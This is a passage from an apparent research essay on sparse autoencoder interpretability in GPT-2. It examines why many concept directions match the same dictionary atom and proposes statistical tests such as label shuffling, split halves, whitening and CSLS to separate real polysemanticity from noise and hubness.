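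Suppose that half of the squared length of each concept direction is noise, as in the earlier example, and that a quarter of the noise lies along one axis. That axis accounts for an eighth of the squared length on average, so an atom on the axis has a typical cosine of 0.35 with a concept direction. If the noise is normally distributed, about 40 per cent of concepts have an absolute cosine above 0.30 with this atom, and about 1 per cent are above 0.70. The probability that eight such matches all have the same sign is 1 in 128.

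This fits the range for atom 14149 surprisingly well, although I chose the two shares for illustration and nobody has measured them.

Forty per cent of 83 concepts would be 33, about four times as many as matched the atom, but some of those 33 would be closer to another atom.

GPT-2 does have a few dominant coordinates. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured how much each of the 768 coordinates contributed to the cosine similarity between tokens in 500,000 random pairs from Wikipedia articles. After eight layers, where Bal's SAE reads the residual stream, the average cosine similarity was 0.461, and three coordinates accounted for 67 per cent of it.

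Much of that similarity comes from a constant that cancels when Bal subtracts the two averages, so how much each coordinate varies matters more. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the three coordinates that vary most, distances between tokens in the remaining 765 explained only 0.7 per cent of the variation in the original distances. Those distances are lengths of differences between activation vectors, and a concept direction is also a difference, so the same coordinates could dominate it.

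However, the dominant coordinates in the models they tested respond especially to full stops, the first token of the input, or both. Each input had 128 tokens, so about one pair in 64 includes a first token, and those few pairs could account for most of the variation in distance. Bal uses last tokens, which avoids the first-token effect but not the effect of full stops. If some of his prompts end in a full stop and others don't, chance differences between the two groups could appear along these coordinates with either sign.

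The Neuronpedia figures are evidence against this explanation for two of the atoms, 17413 and 17241. An atom that reconstructs one of the main axes of variation should fire on a large share of tokens, as the atoms that Sun and colleagues linked to principal components do, but these two fire on about 1 per cent or less. They could still lie along an axis of strong variation among the ends of sentences. These are a small part of all text, but Bal's prompts may have sampled nothing else.

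Dorrell's result would suggest that the dictionary has two opposite atoms for the axis. Even then, noise would give both signs, because an unsigned search could still match most of the concepts to one of the atoms. Unlike a real difference between abstract and concrete subjects, noise should give many of the concepts a different sign when someone writes new prompts.

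## Fourth view: nearest-neighbour search favours a few atoms

The search returns the closest atom for each concept, even if the match is poor or another atom is almost as close. This could produce collisions even if atom 14149 has nothing to do with astronomy, cryptography or law, and the concept directions have little in common. The atom would only need a small advantage across many concepts.

### A search that always returns an atom

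The nearest-atom rule assigns every concept to an atom, however weak the match. Bal applies his cosine threshold after the search, so the 76 GPT-2 concepts that fell below it still count towards the collisions. If he counted only matches of at least 0.5, no atom could have more than seven concepts. Atom 14149 might have only one, because its other seven cosines could all be between 0.30 and 0.50.

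Very few of the bird photographs used in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* show purple underparts, and the paper suggests that its 256-atom SAE saw too few to learn an atom for them. The search still returned an atom as the best match, but none of the four images that activated that atom most strongly showed a bird with purple underparts.

Something similar happened in Bal's toy model. In his first run of the poorer SAE, 17 of the 22 matched atoms never fired when their feature was present. In the abstract, Bal describes these as features that had passed the 0.90 threshold, but in the body of the paper he mentions only one of the 17 that did. Most of the 17 atoms were probably just the closest available. The rate varies a lot between runs, though. When Bal retrained the same design, 18 features passed the threshold, and only three of their matched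 atoms never fired when the feature was present.

The missing option explains why so many matches are weak, but not why they fall on the same few atoms. If the atoms were evenly spread, 76 unrelated concepts with no atom of their own would mostly match different atoms.

### Hubs in high-dimensional data

In 2010, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović described a bias in nearest-neighbour search called hubness. The usual measure is the k-occurrence $N_k(x)$, the number of points that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) takes this measure from their work. Most points have a count near the average in low dimensions, but in high dimensions the distribution is often skewed, with many counts near zero and a few far above the average. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes a software package for measuring and reducing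 hubness, calls the points with very high counts hubs and those with a count of zero antihubs. It lists odd music recommendations among the consequences of hubness.

In Bal's audit, the concepts are the queries and the atoms are the points they can match. Atom 14149 has an $N_1$ of 8, while the average is 83/24,576, or about 0.003.

The standard summary scores don't work with so few queries. *GICDM* (2026) uses the share of antihubs as one measure, but 83 concepts can match at most 83 atoms, so more than 99 per cent of the dictionary would be antihubs whatever the result. The skewness of $N_1$ would also be high, about 17, even if every concept matched a different atom.

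*A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) traces hubs to the centre of the data, because points near the mean tend to be close to many others. The squared distance between a query $q$ and a point $x$ shows why:

$$\|q - x\|^2 = \|q\|^2 - 2\,q \cdot x + \|x\|^2.$$

If the data are centred at zero, a point near the centre has a small $\|x\|^2$, which reduces its squared distance to every query. For points and queries with independent, normally distributed coordinates, this term accounts for about a third of the variance in a typical query's squared distances to the points. It hardly matters in two or three dimensions, because a query usually has some point very close to it. In hundreds of dimensions, no point is close and the distances are nearly equal, so a small advantage shared across queries can determine the nearest neighbour in many searches.

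*Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) reports that hubs appear when each query takes its $k$ nearest points but not when it takes every point within a fixed distance, and that the reason is unclear. But the centrality argument implies some effect in both cases, since a central point lies within a given distance of more queries. If the paper is right, applying a cosine threshold before counting collisions might reduce hubness, because the threshold works like a fixed distance and lets a concept have no neighbour.

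### What carries over to atoms of length one

SAE atoms normally have length one, so none of them is closer to the centre than the others. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) shows how much this matters. For normally distributed points, the skewness of the k-occurrence was −0.10, 2.32 and 11.62 as the number of dimensions increased. When every point was rescaled to length one, the skewness was 0.05, 0.27 and 0.37. The paper used Euclidean distance, but this ranks length-one vectors in the same order as cosine similarity.

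The textbook cause of hubness is therefore absent from Bal's search. What can remain is a preference for certain directions. For an unsigned search, a useful measure of an atom's general advantage is its mean squared cosine with the $n$ concept directions, each scaled to length one:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} \cos^2(v_c, d) = d^\top C\, d, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c v_c v_c^\top.$$

If the concept directions were evenly spread, this value would be about 1/768 for every atom. If they are stretched along some axis, the value is largest for atoms on that axis. Concepts at either end of the axis can match the same atom, so this kind of hubness produces both positive and negative cosines.

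This view overlaps with the previous one, since the concept directions must still share an axis. But the search can turn a very slight stretch along that axis into a large collision. Suppose most atoms have cosines of about 0.036 with a concept, so that the best of them reaches about 0.15. Suppose also that one atom lies along the favoured axis and has cosines 2.5 times as large, typically 0.09, which still accounts for less than 1 per cent of a concept direction's squared length. If this atom's cosines are normally distributed, they exceed 0.15 in size for about 10 per cent of concepts, making it the best match for about eight of the 83. An ordinary atom is the best match for an average of 0.003 concepts, so cosines 2.5 times as large produce more than 2,000 times as many matches.

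This reproduces the number of concepts on atom 14149, but not their cosines. If the cosines had a typical size of 0.09, fewer than one concept in 1,000 would reach 0.30, the lowest value in Bal's range.

Larger cosines are possible if the atoms and concept directions effectively occupy fewer than 768 dimensions, though Bal doesn't report how many they occupy. In about 180 dimensions, the best of 24,576 random cosines is around 0.30, and an atom with the same 2.5-fold advantage would be the best match for about nine concepts. Even then, a cosine of 0.70 would occur for only about one concept in 6,000. Hubness could plausibly explain the weaker matches on atom 14149, but the strongest one needs another explanation.

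### A correction from word translation

Researchers met the same problem when translating words. A program can map a word's vector into the vector space of another language and return the nearest word there. In 2015, Dinu and colleagues reported that some words came up as the nearest neighbour of many unrelated ones. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues introduced a correction called cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which lowers the scores of popular words. For a concept direction $v$ and an atom $d$, it is

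$$\mathrm{CSLS}(v, d) = 2\cos(v, d) - r(v) - r(d).$$

Here $r(v)$ is the concept's mean cosine with its $k$ nearest atoms, and $r(d)$ is the atom's mean cosine with its $k$ nearest concepts. An unsigned version would use absolute values throughout. For a given concept, $r(v)$ is the same for every atom, so it can be left out when ranking them.

Suppose law has a slightly higher cosine with a popular atom than with a more specific one, and $k$ is 3:

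| | Popular atom | Specific atom |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with law | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Cosines with its three nearest concepts | 0.44, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.36, 0.06, 0.03 |
| Mean of the three, $r(d)$ | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| $2\cos(v,d) - r(d)$ | 0.38 | 0.57 |

The popular atom has the higher cosine similarity but the lower CSLS score. With these means, its cosine similarity would have to be more than 0.135 higher than the other atom's for it to remain the best match for "law" under CSLS.

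In *CHORUS*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) used EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and CSLS to identify which of 200 images a person had seen. Their system chose the right image in 78 per cent of cases with one encoder and 73 per cent with another. The simpler calibration they compared it with also used CSLS, so the comparison doesn't show how much CSLS helped.

The correction also suits their task better than Bal's. Each test set has 200 responses to 200 different images, so an image that is ranked first for ten responses must be wrong for at least nine. There is no similar limit on how many concepts an atom can represent.

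For that reason, CSLS would also demote an atom that really is polysemantic, so a collision that disappears under CSLS could have been genuine. Suppose an atom mixes eight perpendicular concepts equally, which gives it a cosine of 0.35 with each. If $k$ is 8, its $r(d)$ and its score are both 0.35. An atom with a cosine of only 0.20 with law and zero with the other seven scores 0.40 − 0.025, or about 0.38, and replaces the first atom as the best match for law. The collision shrinks even though the first atom accounts for three times as much of the law direction.

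The correction also depends on which concepts the researcher includes. If Bal added ten branches of law to his list, an accurate atom for law would be close to all of them, and CSLS would penalise it for that. CSLS still returns an atom for every concept, so it doesn't add the missing "no match" option.

### High scores without a good match

A larger dictionary can produce better matches because it offers more candidates. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* tested this on untrained SAEs with random weights. Their scores, which compare an atom's firing with human labels, rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 atoms, on both sets of images and with both vision models. The paper therefore subtracts the untrained score from the trained one before comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

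The same thing happens with cosines, though more mildly. In 768 dimensions, the best random match is about 0.10 with 128 atoms, 0.13 with 4,096 and 0.15 with 24,576.

The score can still mislead after the baseline is subtracted. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the adjusted score kept rising as the dictionary grew to 2,048 atoms. But when the researchers edited one attribute in an image and checked whether the matched atoms responded, the response peaked in a much smaller dictionary and then fell sharply. The matched atoms in larger dictionaries agreed better with the labels but were less sensitive to the attributes themselves.

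Bal could match his 83 concept directions to random atoms and count the collisions. This baseline would include collisions caused by overlap among the concept directions but not those that arise because training has clustered the atoms, so a low count would not rule out hubness in the trained dictionary.

A decoder vector can also have a high cosine with a feature when its atom has little to do with that feature's effect. The two atoms that did not fire in Bal's better toy SAE had cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998 with their features. Among the atoms that fired, the correlation between cosine and the logarithm of ablation specificity was 0.86 in the better SAE but only 0.47 in the poorer one. Bal calls cosine similarity "a fair-weather instrument" because it is least informative for the dictionaries that most need checking.

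One atom in the poorer SAE matched its feature with a cosine of 0.924, but whether Bal's audit counted it as silent depended on whether it ran on Windows or Linux. The atom's score was so close to the TopK cutoff that rounding differences determined whether it fired. The continuous measurements from the two systems agreed to four decimal places.

### The dispute over one-to-one assignment

One-to-one assignment would spread the concepts over different atoms, but Bal rejects it because it would hide real collisions, such as the antipodal pairs in his toy model. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* gives another case where it is correct for concepts to share an atom. The attributes "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may all use one atom for yellow, together with other atoms for the part of the bird, and a one-to-one assignment cannot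 represent this.

But assignment hides a collision only if the researcher doesn't report how much it lowers the similarity between concepts and their matched atoms. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, already report a suitable measure for comparing two dictionaries, the mean unsigned cosine under the best one-to-one matching, which was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs. Bal could calculate this mean for his concepts and report how far it falls below the mean under nearest-atom matching. In the three-concept example, the total fell by 0.07 when the concepts had good alternatives and by 0.55 when they didn't.

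The mean alone could still hide large losses for some concepts. Bal's four atoms matched 22 concepts, so at least 18 would have to move to other atoms. If each of those lost 0.20 in cosine, the mean over all 83 concepts would fall by only 0.04. Listing the loss for each concept would show these drops. It would also help with the toy collisions, because a small loss for feature 8 would indicate a second atom close to its axis.

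However, assignment shares a flaw with nearest-atom matching, since it matches every concept to an atom when there are enough atoms. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) uses assignment to name concept directions in a vision-language model by pairing each direction with the average image of one class. This gives every direction a name, even if no class fits it well.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) shows how weak such pairs can be. It compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one SAE design for Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of features had a strict match after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million. The Hungarian algorithm still pairs up all the features in both cases. The paper also notes that two features can be partners under both the encoder and the decoder matching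 and have only moderate cosines.

A researcher can fix this by giving each concept a "no match" entry with a fixed similarity, so that the concept is matched to a real atom only if that improves the total. If the fixed similarity were Bal's threshold of 0.5, at least 76 of the 83 concepts would take the "no match" entry, so the choice of matching rule would affect at most seven.

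## Tests that need only the prompts' activations and the dictionary

The four views lead to different predictions about what happens to a collision when someone changes the prompts' labels, the sample of prompts or the similarity measure. Most of the tests need only 1,328 activation vectors (16 for each of the 83 concepts) and the SAE's decoder weights. Nobody appears to have published results from these tests on the GPT-2 collisions, so what follows about atom 14149 is prediction.

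### Shuffling the labels

There are 12,870 ways to divide a concept's 16 prompts into two groups of eight. An unsigned search ignores the order of the groups, which leaves 6,435 distinct divisions. One of these is the real division, with all the concept prompts in one group. The test computes a direction for each of the other 6,434 and counts how often atom 14149 is the nearest atom. If it is the nearest for 5 per cent of the divisions of law's 16 prompts, it matches directions built from these prompts whether or not those directions separate law from anything else.

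Most shuffled directions still contain some of the concept. If $k$ of the eight concept prompts land in the first group, the shuffled direction keeps $(k-4)/4$ of the true difference. The absolute value of this fraction is zero in 38 per cent of divisions, a quarter in 49 per cent and at least half in the other 13 per cent. Counting wins only in the 2,450 balanced divisions is cleaner, because they put four concept prompts in each group so that the concept cancels.

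The balanced divisions can also be used to estimate the sampling error in the real direction, because their directions have the same expected squared length as that error. If the real direction's squared length is twice theirs, about half of that squared length is due to sampling error.

Each shuffle has to repeat the whole search. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) follows this rule by giving its shuffled runs the same shortlist sizes, search budget and thresholds as the real one. It matters here because atom 14149 attracted attention by having the most matches. The fair comparison is the largest number of concepts on any atom after all 83 sets of labels have been shuffled independently. For $B$ shuffled audits, *ParaGeo* (2026) gives the standard estimate of the p-value,

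$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1},$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ would be 8. If none of 1,000 shuffled audits put eight concepts on one atom, $\hat p$ would be about 0.001.

Cosines can overstate how well shuffled directions match a feature. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used 200 shuffles to test whether SAE features distinguish two groups of prompts. The largest difference in mean activation was 31.55, compared with an average of 1.43 for the shuffles. The paper used raw differences because dividing by each feature's spread made the result larger under random labels than under real ones. A cosine also divides by the direction's length, and shuffled directions are usually shorter, so it would help to report the undivided projection $v_c \cdot d$ as well.

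Frequent wins would favour noise along a dominant axis, or a hub, as the explanation. But the atom could also win often if it does respond to law and the eight law prompts express law with very different strengths, because the prompts would then vary along the atom's direction even within the law group.

Even if an atom rarely wins after shuffling, the concept may not be why it won before. Shuffling removes every consistent difference between the two groups, including differences in style, so an atom for full stops would lose its advantage just as an atom for law would.

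*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses both label shuffling and random directions with the same covariance as the model's activations as baselines. If atom 14149 were the nearest match for many of those random directions, the prompts would not be needed to explain the collision. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses a different baseline for some of its measures, shuffling the dimensions of the activation vectors. That would work badly here because it would scatter GPT-2's few dominant coordinates, making a collision caused by those coordinates look significant.

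If Bal wrote each contrast prompt as the partner of a concept prompt, the shuffles should only swap labels within pairs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses this kind of test, which is exact if the paired differences are symmetric around zero. Eight pairs allow 128 arrangements, ignoring overall sign, so the p-value for one concept could not be lower than about 0.008.

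### Splitting the prompts in half

Each group in a balanced division contains four prompts with the concept and four without, so it also gives its own estimate of the concept direction. If the match between law and atom 14149 is sound, the estimates from both groups should match that atom with the same sign.

The cosine between the two estimates shows how reliable the full direction is. Halving the sample doubles the squared length of the noise. If noise makes up half of the full direction's squared length, the two halves should have a cosine of about $1/(1+2) = 0.33$. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026), which splits people's responses in half, corrects for the smaller sample with the Spearman–Brown formula,

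$$r_{\text{SB}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

For $r = 0.33$ this gives 0.50, the cosine to expect between the law direction and a new one built from 16 fresh prompts.

The halves agree too often if the test covers only matches selected by the full audit. The full direction is the average of the two halves, so when its cosine with the feature is high, both halves are likely to have cosines of the same sign, even if the match is noise. If the noise is normally distributed with a typical cosine of 0.35, as in the earlier example of a dominant axis, the halves would have opposite signs in about 39 per cent of divisions for a match at 0.30 but only 5 per cent for a match at 0.70. Without the selection, they would have opposite signs half the time.

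We could solve this problem by using new prompts, or by finding the collisions with one half of the prompts and checking them with the other. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) take a similar precaution in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. To check whether a word pair such as "king" and "queen" fits a concept direction, they compute the direction without that pair.

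A stable direction can still be a poor guide to the concept. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) built each direction from 250 training samples, but steering with these directions moved 29 to 43 per cent of all samples the wrong way. A related thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that seven types of prompt gave distinct directions for the same behaviour. Two halves of one set of prompts share that set's peculiarities, so they can give similar directions even if a different type of prompt would not.

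Disagreement is ambiguous too, because four prompts of each kind may simply be too few.

### Removing what the directions share

If all 83 concept directions contain the same component, it will appear in their mean. When each direction has length 1, the squared length of the mean equals the average of the cosines between all pairs, including each direction's cosine of 1 with itself. Unrelated directions would have a mean of length about 0.11. If every two different directions had a cosine of 0.25, the mean would have length 0.51.

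Centring subtracts this mean from every concept direction and repeats the search. Subtracting the average activation vector from every prompt's activation would leave the concept directions unchanged, because a difference in means cancels any constant, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) note in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*.

Centring fails if the shared component has different signs in different concepts, because the positive and negative values then cancel in the mean. Centring can also create collisions. Suppose half the directions have a component of 0.5 along atom 14149 and the other half have none. After centring, the first half have 0.25 and the second half −0.25, so concepts with no connection to the atom may now match it.

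Projecting out the leading component avoids both problems. It finds the unit vector $u$ along which the directions have the largest mean squared component, and replaces each $v_c$ with $v_c - (v_c \cdot u)\,u$. The signs of the directions don't affect the result. However, $u$ can contain some of the concepts themselves. If only eight of the directions are related, and each pair of them has a cosine of 0.25 because of one shared part, $u$ points along their sum. The shared part accounts for only 73 per cent of the sum's squared length, and the rest comes from what is specific to each of the eight concepts.

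Both methods can also remove a meaning that the concepts really share. If atom 14149 stands for specialised writing, centring would remove its matches with astronomy, cryptography and law as readily as matches based on punctuation. The outcome also depends on the list of concepts. If most of them are sciences, the mean would contain much of what makes a text scientific.

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers and two prompts of each kind instead of eight. The activation vectors record formality, length and the strength of each topic, and the dictionary has one atom for each of these.

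| Prompt | Formality | Own topic | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, present | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Law, present | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Law, absent | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Law, absent | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Glassblowing, present | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Glassblowing, present | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Glassblowing, absent | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Glassblowing, absent | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The law direction is (3, 2, −0.5), with a cosine of 0.82 with the formality atom and 0.55 with the law atom. The glassblowing direction is (2, 1, 0.5), with cosines of 0.87 and 0.44. Both concepts therefore match the formality atom, law because its prompts are all more formal than their contrast prompts, and glassblowing because formality varies widely among its prompts.

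Four prompts allow two divisions besides the real one. For law, the shuffled directions are (0, 0, −1.5) and (0, 0, −0.5), so the length atom is the best match both times. For glassblowing, they are (6, 0, −0.5) and (4, 0, −0.5), so the formality atom is the best match both times.

Splitting the law prompts into halves gives (3, 2, −1) and (3, 2, 0), which match the formality atom with the same sign. The glassblowing halves, (6, 1, 0) and (−2, 1, 1), also match it, but with opposite signs. Pairing the prompts the other way leads to the same conclusions.

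Centring needs more concepts, so suppose we add astronomy, with direction (3, 2, 0), where the second coordinate is its own topic. After we scale all three directions to length one and subtract their mean, law has 0.37 on its topic and −0.02 on formality, and glassblowing has 0.29 on its topic and 0.03 on formality. Each of the three concepts now matches its own topic atom, so centring removes the collision, but it doesn't show that law and glassblowing collided for different reasons.

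This worked only because the glassblowing noise happened to be positive. If the direction were (−2, 1, 0.5), much of the formality would cancel in the mean. Law would keep 0.56 on formality and 0.37 on its topic, and all three concepts would still match the formality atom. Projecting out the leading component would separate them in both cases.

### Whitening and the choice of inner product

A cosine depends on the choice of inner product, which defines lengths and angles. Park and colleagues show that training a language model doesn't settle this choice for its last layer. The model's predictions depend only on the products $\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)$, where $\lambda(x)$ is a vector for the text and $\gamma(y)$ is a vector for a possible next word. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves every prediction the same but can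 change the cosines between word vectors.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proposes choosing the inner product so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, are perpendicular. Under further assumptions, the inverse covariance of the word vectors defines such an inner product. In LLaMA-2, this choice made most pairs of 27 concepts nearly perpendicular. The theory allows other choices, and the paper says it doesn't cover intermediate layers, where Bal's SAE sits.

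A practical version for layer 8 uses $\Sigma$, the covariance of the activation vectors at that layer, and replaces the cosine with

$$\cos_\Sigma(v, d) = \frac{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}{\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}\;\sqrt{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}}.$$

This is called whitening because it rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 4 along one axis and 1 along another, and one atom lies along each axis. A concept direction of (2, 1) has cosines of 0.89 and 0.45 with the two atoms. Whitening turns it into (0.5, 1), and the cosines become 0.45 and 0.89, so the second atom becomes the nearest.

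If atom 14149 is the best match for so many concepts because of noise along a dominant axis, whitening should remove most of its matches. Whitening would also weaken the matches of an atom for a common, meaningful feature, because that atom lies along a direction of high variance that the feature itself partly creates.

A good argument for keeping the ordinary cosine is that the dictionary already depends on Euclidean geometry. Yao and colleagues point out that the SAE's reconstruction loss measures squared Euclidean distance, which in general only rotations, reflections and shifts preserve. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give an example from GPT-2 small, where SAEs tended to learn only the stronger of two attributes, even when the difference in strength was slight. The ordinary cosine measures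 how well an atom can reconstruct a concept direction, but it is less suited to judging whether the model processes two concepts similarly.

Studies of word vectors disagree about how much whitening matters. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reached similar conclusions with and without it. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested Park and colleagues' geometry as a way to align representations across languages and found no measurable benefit in 17 models. But *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) found that a dictionary trained on unwhitened word vectors had no meaningful features.

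The useful result after whitening is whether the same concepts still share an atom. A fall in the cosines would not be informative by itself. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a LessWrong post, reports that whitening makes even random word vectors from an untrained model look perpendicular.

Estimating the covariance also takes far more data than the concept prompts provide. Even if activations varied equally in every direction, the variances estimated from 1,328 independent vectors would range from about 0.06 to 3.1 times the true variance. Whitening divides by these estimates, so it would greatly exaggerate some directions. With 100,000 independent vectors, the range narrows to 0.83 to 1.18. Activations from ordinary text would be easy to collect, although neighbouring tokens are not independent.

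### Margins, thresholds and other matching rules

The margin is the gap between a concept's best cosine and its second best. Suppose half of a concept direction's squared length is noise, spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. The difference between its cosines with two unrelated atoms then has a standard deviation of about 0.036, so noise could easily produce a margin of 0.02. Noise concentrated along one atom's axis would make larger margins unreliable too.

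A wide margin shows that the atom is clearly the closest, but a consistent difference in punctuation could also produce one. A good match can still have a narrow margin if the runner-up is a near-copy of the winner that split off from the same feature. Reporting the cosine between the two atoms would reveal this.

Bal's advice to report results at several thresholds applies to collisions too, because a large collision of matches near 0.30 means less than one of matches near 0.70. The shuffles can also provide a threshold for each concept, by requiring the real match to exceed the best cosine in 95 per cent of that concept's shuffles. Unlike a fixed cutoff of 0.5, this threshold accounts for how much the concept's prompts vary. About four of the 83 concepts would still pass by chance.

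Repeating the match with CSLS, which penalises popular atoms, and with one-to-one assignment shows how good the alternatives are. A small drop in match quality for each concept that moves to another atom would suggest that the shared atom was only slightly better, as expected with hubness. A large drop would be consistent with a polysemantic atom or a missing direction, but a strong shared component could also cause it.

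### Signs and mutual cosines

At the cosines in Bal's audit, two concepts can share an atom without resembling each other. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the fact that two directions very close to one atom must be nearly parallel, up to sign. If two directions both have a positive cosine $c$ with an atom, their cosine with each other is at least $2c^2 - 1$. This minimum is 0.999 when $c$ is 0.9997, as in the toy model, but −0.02 when $c$ is 0.70 and −0.82 when $c$ is 0.30. A published table for atom 14149 therefore needs the eight concepts' signed cosines with the atom and the 28 cosines between pairs of concepts.

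An antipodal pair would stand out as a mutual cosine near −1. For the other explanations, it helps to remove the atom's own direction from each concept and compare what is left. If concepts $i$ and $j$ have cosines $c_i$ and $c_j$ with the atom and $r_{ij}$ with each other, the cosine between the remainders is

$$\frac{r_{ij} - c_i c_j}{\sqrt{(1-c_i^2)(1-c_j^2)}}.$$

Removing the atom's component from each concept leaves a remainder, and the cosine between two remainders depends on why the atom matches both concepts. If the atom is an equal mix of eight perpendicular concepts, it has a cosine of 0.35 with each, and any two remainders have a cosine of −1/7, or about −0.14. If the concepts share only the atom's direction, their remainders are unrelated and the cosine is zero. If the concepts share a larger part that the atom matches imperfectly, the cosine is positive. For example, if two concepts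 have cosines of 0.30 with the atom and 0.25 with each other, their remainders have a cosine of 0.18.

The first step is to reverse the concept direction of each negative match, so that all eight cosines with the atom are positive. The original signs are still useful because a concept with a negative cosine can't be one of the atom's meanings.

Positive cosines between concept directions might come from shared contrast prompts. If two otherwise unrelated concepts use the same eight contrast prompts, and half of each direction's squared length is noise, the expected cosine between their directions is 0.25. Checking the prompts would show whether the concepts shared them.

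### What each view predicts

The table splits the third view in two because a consistent difference in style behaves differently from sampling noise. For the second view, it uses the version in which a broad atom takes the place of several missing ones.

| Test | Several meanings | Broad atom stands in | Consistent style | Sampling noise | Hubness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced shuffles | Atom rarely wins | Atom rarely wins | Atom rarely wins | Atom often wins | Atom often wins |
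| Halves | Atom and sign stay | Atom and sign stay | Atom and sign stay | Sign often changes | Atom often changes |
| Shared components removed | Collision stays | Collision shrinks | Collision shrinks | Collision shrinks | Collision shrinks |
| Whitening | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Collision shrinks | Collision probably shrinks |
| Loss under one-to-one assignment | Large | Large | Varies | Varies | Small |
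| Signs | Positive | Positive | Either | Mixed | Mixed |
| Cosines between remainders | Slightly negative | Zero or positive | Zero or positive | Near zero | Near zero |

These predictions are tendencies, and a collision may have more than one cause. The tests are best at detecting noise, since none of the first three explanations predicts frequent wins in the balanced shuffles or signs that change between halves. Noise and hubness are harder to tell apart, but the size of the cosines helps, because hubness alone is unlikely to produce a match at 0.70.

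A broad atom and a consistent writing style look almost the same in every row, because in both cases many concept directions really share a component. No calculation on these prompts can show whether scholarly language is part of what "law" means or a result of how Bal wrote about it. Only negative signs would be evidence against the broad atom.

Unlike the other two cases, an atom with several meanings should keep its matches when the shared components are removed, but this assumes the concepts are unrelated in GPT-2. If they overlap, the atom could lose its matches too. None of these tests uses the encoder, so they can't show whether the atom fires on the concepts it matches.

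## Tests that run the model

Checking whether atom 14149 fires on the concepts it matches takes one pass of Bal's existing prompts through the first eight layers of GPT-2 and the SAE's encoder. Ablation and steering take more compute because they also run the rest of the model. New prompts take time to write, and a new dictionary may need a training run.

### Does the atom fire?

For concept $c$ and atom $j$, the fired fraction is the share of $N$ concept-present inputs on which the atom is active:

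$$f_{c,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[z_j(x_n) > 0\big].$$

With eight prompts per concept, a result of zero is weak evidence. An atom that fires on 30 per cent of law prompts would fire on none of the eight about 6 per cent of the time. Bal's toy models had 500 inputs per feature, so a zero there was much stronger evidence.

A few firings are more informative, because most atoms are rarely active. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, the post that announced Bloom's SAEs, gives an average of about 70 active atoms per token for the ninth SAE, apparently the one Bal used. The average atom therefore fires on about 0.28 per cent of tokens and has a 2 per cent chance of firing on at least one of eight random tokens. But the last tokens of Bal's prompts aren't random, and an atom that responds to the ends of sentences could fire on most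 of them.

The fired fraction needs a comparison. An atom that fires on all 1,328 prompts has a fired fraction of 1 for astronomy, cryptography and law, but this is no evidence that it has three meanings. Subtracting the fired fraction on the concept's contrast prompts gives a simple measure of selectivity, and the prompts for the other 82 concepts provide a second check. If another atom fires on the contrast prompts for law but not on the law prompts, its match with law comes from the contrast prompts.

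The same pass gives the activations of all 24,576 atoms, so it can also reveal atoms that the cosine search missed. If another atom fires on the law prompts and almost nothing else, the dictionary does have an atom for law. The pass can also help test whether the dictionary has an atom for each end of the axis. If it does, an atom that points the opposite way to 14149 should fire on the prompts for concepts with negative cosines.

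### Precision, recall and reading examples

A larger test uses ordinary text that people have labelled by subject. Precision, $P$, is the share of the atom's firings that fall on text about the concept. Recall, $R$, is the share of the concept's text on which the atom fires. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* combines them in the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

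and matches each concept to the atom with the highest score.

An atom's F1 depends heavily on how much of the test text contains the concept. On Bal's prompts, half of which contain the concept, an atom that always fires has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. If 1 per cent of ordinary text is about law, the same atom would have an F1 of 0.02 for law on that text.

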